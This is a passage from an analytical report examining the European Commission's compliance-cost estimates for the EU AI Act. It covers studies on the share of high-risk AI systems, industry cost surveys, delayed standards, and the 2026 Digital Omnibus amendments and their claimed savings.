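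Mueller's figure of €400,000, or 40% of profit, is the upper estimate for setting up a quality management system plus a year of upkeep. CEPS suggested that he had added the two numbers himself, but the support study gives the same sum, €401,450, as the upper limit for a firm of 100 employees. That is too high for the firm he described. Tech Monitor reported that he meant a business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, and the study estimated first-year costs of €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of 50. The upper estimate would be 32% of the €1 million profit his claim implies. That is still a heavy burden for a small firm, although it could reuse most of the system for later products.

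The Commission left these costs out of its total. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already have such systems and that including the cost would be "misleading". An official told Tech Monitor that building one from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case", and that companies that already had one would face no additional costs.

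The support study contradicts the claim about additional costs. Devenyi and colleagues estimated that a firm of 100 employees with an existing system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it, have it audited and certify one product. (The column headings in their cost table are the wrong way round, but the text makes clear which firms the figures describe.)

Whether companies have quality management systems depends on the industry. Makers of medical devices and machinery usually do, because product law has long required outside checks. Most of the listed uses, such as recruitment, involve stand-alone software outside that law, and the Commission gave no evidence that providers in these areas had such systems. These providers would not need an outside audit, which makes compliance cheaper than Mueller suggested. On the study's figures, a firm with 100 employees would still pay roughly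 €85,000 to €165,000 to set up the procedures, train staff and write the documentation, plus the yearly salary. That is at least twelve times the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 per system. Neither side knew how many providers were in this position, so nobody could say how much the omission changed the total.

### What the estimates left out

None of these calculations measures what any company spent to comply with the law. Later desk studies had the same limitation. One, described by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, estimated costs for a modelled small firm and adapted the support study's cost model for one of its four scenarios.

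Devenyi and colleagues also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, although a start-up association had told them that small firms depend on such advice. They did not estimate the cost of delays while products wait for certification. They calculated staff costs per year but multiplied them only by the number of systems developed that year, so their total omits the upkeep of older systems. Including these costs would raise their estimate.

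The Commission's method could also overstate the additional cost. The Commission compared the law with a scenario with no national AI laws, although it expected member states to pass some. The estimates therefore leave out any money the EU law might save companies that would otherwise have had to follow several national laws.

The Commission had also not quantified the law's benefits. It told Tech Monitor that legal certainty and public trust would encourage companies to invest, while Mueller said there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI start-ups. In *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), the consultancy Intellera called for a separate European study of the law's benefits and its actual effects on small firms.

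## What company surveys, negotiations and implementation have shown

The Commission cited no data for its assumption that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Since 2022, several organisations have classified real products to see how many would fall under the law's main duties. Companies have also estimated their compliance costs.

### How many systems are high-risk

In October and November 2022, AI associations asked 113 start-ups and other AI developers in six EU countries which risk class their main product would fall into. According to the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), 33% to 50% of these products would be high-risk. The companies classified themselves, and about a third of them had not studied the draft law before the survey. The organisers used the results to call for changes to the draft, and companies worried about the law may have been more likely to reply.

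One of the organisers, the German initiative appliedAI, then classified systems itself. Its *AI Act* (2023) applied the drafts of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council to AI systems used in companies. It classified 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. It discussed unclear cases in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

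The sample was small, at 106 systems according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), and came from a library developed in a project with Germany's economics ministry. About 19 of the systems were clearly high-risk, and a slightly different selection could have brought the share below 15%. The institute also warns on the database's web page that the systems come mainly from industry and that the 2023 classifications ignore the exemptions later added to Article 6.

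*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published by the appliedAI Institute in 2026, is the largest study. It covers 2,451 uses of AI described on the websites and in the product materials of 628 German start-ups. A language model classified each use under the final law, and legal experts reviewed the results. The researchers then assigned each company the class of its riskiest use, but could not classify 69 companies. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties (such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot), and 48.3% were low-risk.

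| Study | Sample | Who classified | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Act Impact Survey* | 113 start-ups and other developers | The companies | 33–50% | Not given separately |
| appliedAI | 106 systems used in companies | appliedAI | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute | 628 German start-ups | A language model and human reviewers | 23% of all companies | 11% |

The Commission's range of 5% to 15% refers to the share of AI applications that are high-risk, but the appliedAI Institute counted high-risk companies. Its data therefore do not establish its conclusion that the range does not apply to German AI start-ups. The start-ups had about four uses of AI each, and one high-risk use is enough for a company to count as high-risk. The 142 high-risk companies could have as few as 142 high-risk uses between them, which is 6% of the 2,451 uses. The real number is probably larger, since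 a company that makes one medical tool may well make others, but the share of applications could still be within the Commission's range.

The institute also left out the Article 6 exemptions, which would lower its figure. Classifying the 69 unclear companies could raise it to at most 34%. Some of these cases depended on details that no website gives. For example, software that monitors batteries may be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Similarly, software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

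Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, likewise found that classification is complex in practice and requires legal, technical and sector expertise. Providers have to do this work even if their system turns out not to be high-risk. The Commission's 2021 total covered only high-risk systems, so it left that cost out.

None of these samples represents the whole economy, where much AI does routine work inside large companies. But they make the lower end of the Commission's range look doubtful. If a quarter of all applications were high-risk, the Commission's method would give a cost of about €750 million a year, 50% more than its published maximum. Option 4, the rejected plan to regulate all AI, would then have covered only four times as many systems as the preferred option.

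### What companies expected to pay

In the *AI Act Impact Survey*, 63 respondents estimated their compliance costs. Half gave figures between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more. These figures are close to the support study's estimate of €193,000 to €330,050 for a firm with no quality management system. They only weakly confirm that estimate, because the respondents were predicting the cost of an unfinished law and some may have known the published figures. The survey also attributes the support study's range to the impact assessment, which had left those costs out.

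The survey is inconsistent about how many companies were considering relocating or giving up AI development. Its summary gives 16%, but its detailed results give about 12%. In the detailed results, about 16% is the share of companies that expected the law to help their business.

Interviews better explain the reasons for such answers. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, commissioned the research firm Savanta to interview nine start-ups and small firms in March and April 2023. The association had an interest in lighter rules, and it chose the firms from nominees for its award for promising companies. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* acknowledges that the figures are not representative.

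About two-thirds of the nine had only a basic knowledge of the draft, and most were waiting for the final text before making changes. They could not calculate their costs, but they expected to need lawyers, whose fees the support study had left out, and staff who could translate legal requirements for engineers. Their greatest concern was the time employees would have to take away from developing products. Half thought compliance would take 6 to 12 months once the technical standards were final, and others expected longer. Participants welcomed having one set of rules instead of 27, which gives some support to the Commission's argument about fragmentation.

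The first figures on actual spending concern a duty that was not in the 2021 proposal. Since February 2025, providers and users of any AI system have had to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. In September 2025, the Commission surveyed companies in the AI Pact, whose members promise to follow parts of the law early, and received 44 responses. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that 54% of those who answered the question had extra costs because they were unsure what the duty required. Some 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 11% at more than €50,000. Nearly half of the respondents had more than 750 employees, so smaller companies probably spend much less.

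### How the figures entered the negotiations

In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss asked the two parliamentary committees in charge of the law to commission a substitute assessment that would re-examine the share of AI systems classed as high-risk and the compliance costs.

His paper shows how the estimates changed as people repeated them. He attributed the support study's assumption of a 10% high-risk share to the impact assessment. He wrote that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000", which was roughly the support study's upper limit for a firm of 100 employees. He also said that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected the draft because it predicted high costs, but the Board had complained that the draft did not show how high the costs would be.

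Some of his questions were better than his figures. He asked whether legislators should shorten the high-risk list if it turned out to cover more systems than the Commission had predicted, which would have made the cost estimate a limit on the law's scope. He also asked why the Commission had not considered small firms that might avoid AI because of its cost. The Commission had no estimate of how many would, and the later surveys record only firms' intentions.

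The text meanwhile moved away from the version that Commission staff had costed. In the *AI Act Impact Survey*, 45% of respondents considered their system to be general-purpose AI, and the organisers objected that nobody had assessed the effect of regulating it. That percentage is of little use for judging the final law, whose general-purpose duties fall only on model developers. But the objection was sound, and in 2025 Commission staff confirmed that the impact assessment had not covered obligations added during the negotiations.

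### Standards, liability rules and national staff

The 2021 assessment assumed that many harmonised standards would exist within three to four years, by 2024 or 2025. This mattered for costs because, without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what the law's general requirements mean for its product.

The Commission did not ask the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards until May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second that August. The first standard appeared in October 2026, five and a half years after the assessment, while the others were still in development. The published standard covers quality management systems, so it should help with the cost that caused most of the dispute in 2021. Following it gives companies a legal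 presumption of compliance only once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal.

In the 2021 assessment, the Commission also held that fully meeting two of its objectives would require both the AI law and new liability rules. It proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had given the directive's impact assessment a "positive with reservations" verdict in *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The directive would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI output that led to the harm.

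In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so that October. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 keeps part of the plan. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination by a recruitment tool. By the assessment's own reasoning, the EU can now meet those two objectives only in part.

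Third, the assessment estimated that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time staff for enforcement. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Many governments told the Commission that they lacked money and staff, partly because private companies compete for the same experts.

Under the final law, governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' resources. A 2025 European Commission staff document estimates how many people the authorities need, not how many they employ. The staff calculated that, to supervise only systems built on general-purpose models, ten member states would need at least ten people each and the other 17 at least one each, or 117 in total. These numbers fall within the 2021 range but cover only part of the authorities' work. The staff proposed giving most of this supervision to the AI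 Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, which they thought could do it with 55 people.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Because standards and authorities were missing, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk duties to begin once standards or similar aids were available, or on a final date at the latest. The Parliament preferred the certainty of fixed dates and voted by 569 to 45 for a position that included them in March 2026, as *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports.

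The Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. These dates apply even if the standards are still incomplete.

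The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* states that the delays had produced a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features that only improve a product's convenience or performance, so fewer systems should be high-risk than under the 2024 text. Machinery leaves the full high-risk regime too, but Articles 2 and 3 require the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so manufacturers will still bear much of the compliance cost under a different law.

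Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly gained time. That is largely right for providers of listed uses such as recruitment software. Makers of regulated products benefit more, because the new definition may take some of their systems out of the high-risk class.

The staff document published with the proposal estimated that the amendments would save €297 million to €433 million a year:

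| Change | Yearly saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No company duty to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies |
| Later high-risk duties | €68–204 million | 34% of the 2021 cost estimates |
| Supervision by the AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer staff |
| Simpler documents for mid-sized firms | €2.5 million | €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies |
| No registration of exempted systems | €0.15 million | 2.5 hours for each of 1,485 companies |

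The largest saving is based on an assumed cost of €1,000 per company and on the assumption that companies would no longer have any duty to train staff. The final regulation keeps a softer duty to take measures to support employees' knowledge of AI, so part of the saving will not occur.

The second figure comes from the AI Pact survey, in which companies estimated how much more compliance would cost without standards. One-fifth expected an increase of at least 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The staff's average of 34% results from using the middle of each range, 80% for the top group and zero for the missing answers. Among the companies that answered, the average is about 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. But the percentages fit a group of only 15 or 30 respondents, so the result depends on the answers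 of 9 or 18 companies. The staff also listed the saving as recurring every year, although it can last only as long as the delay.

The estimate for mid-sized firms contains a smaller error. The staff noted that 41% of large companies use AI, but their total of 1,250 firms matches a calculation that omits this percentage. Including it gives about 520 firms and a saving of roughly €1 million.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and objected that the Commission had not comprehensively assessed the package's effects. The criticism applies to the AI figures, because Commission staff accepted that postponement could delay the protection of fundamental rights and judged this proportionate, but did not estimate how many people it would affect.

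The European Commission did not revise its 2021 estimates. Its staff wrote that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" because most of the law did not yet apply. They started from the 2021 totals for compliance and outside checks, and reused the 5% to 15% share to estimate how many companies would benefit. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, between one and two years after the duties for listed uses begin.
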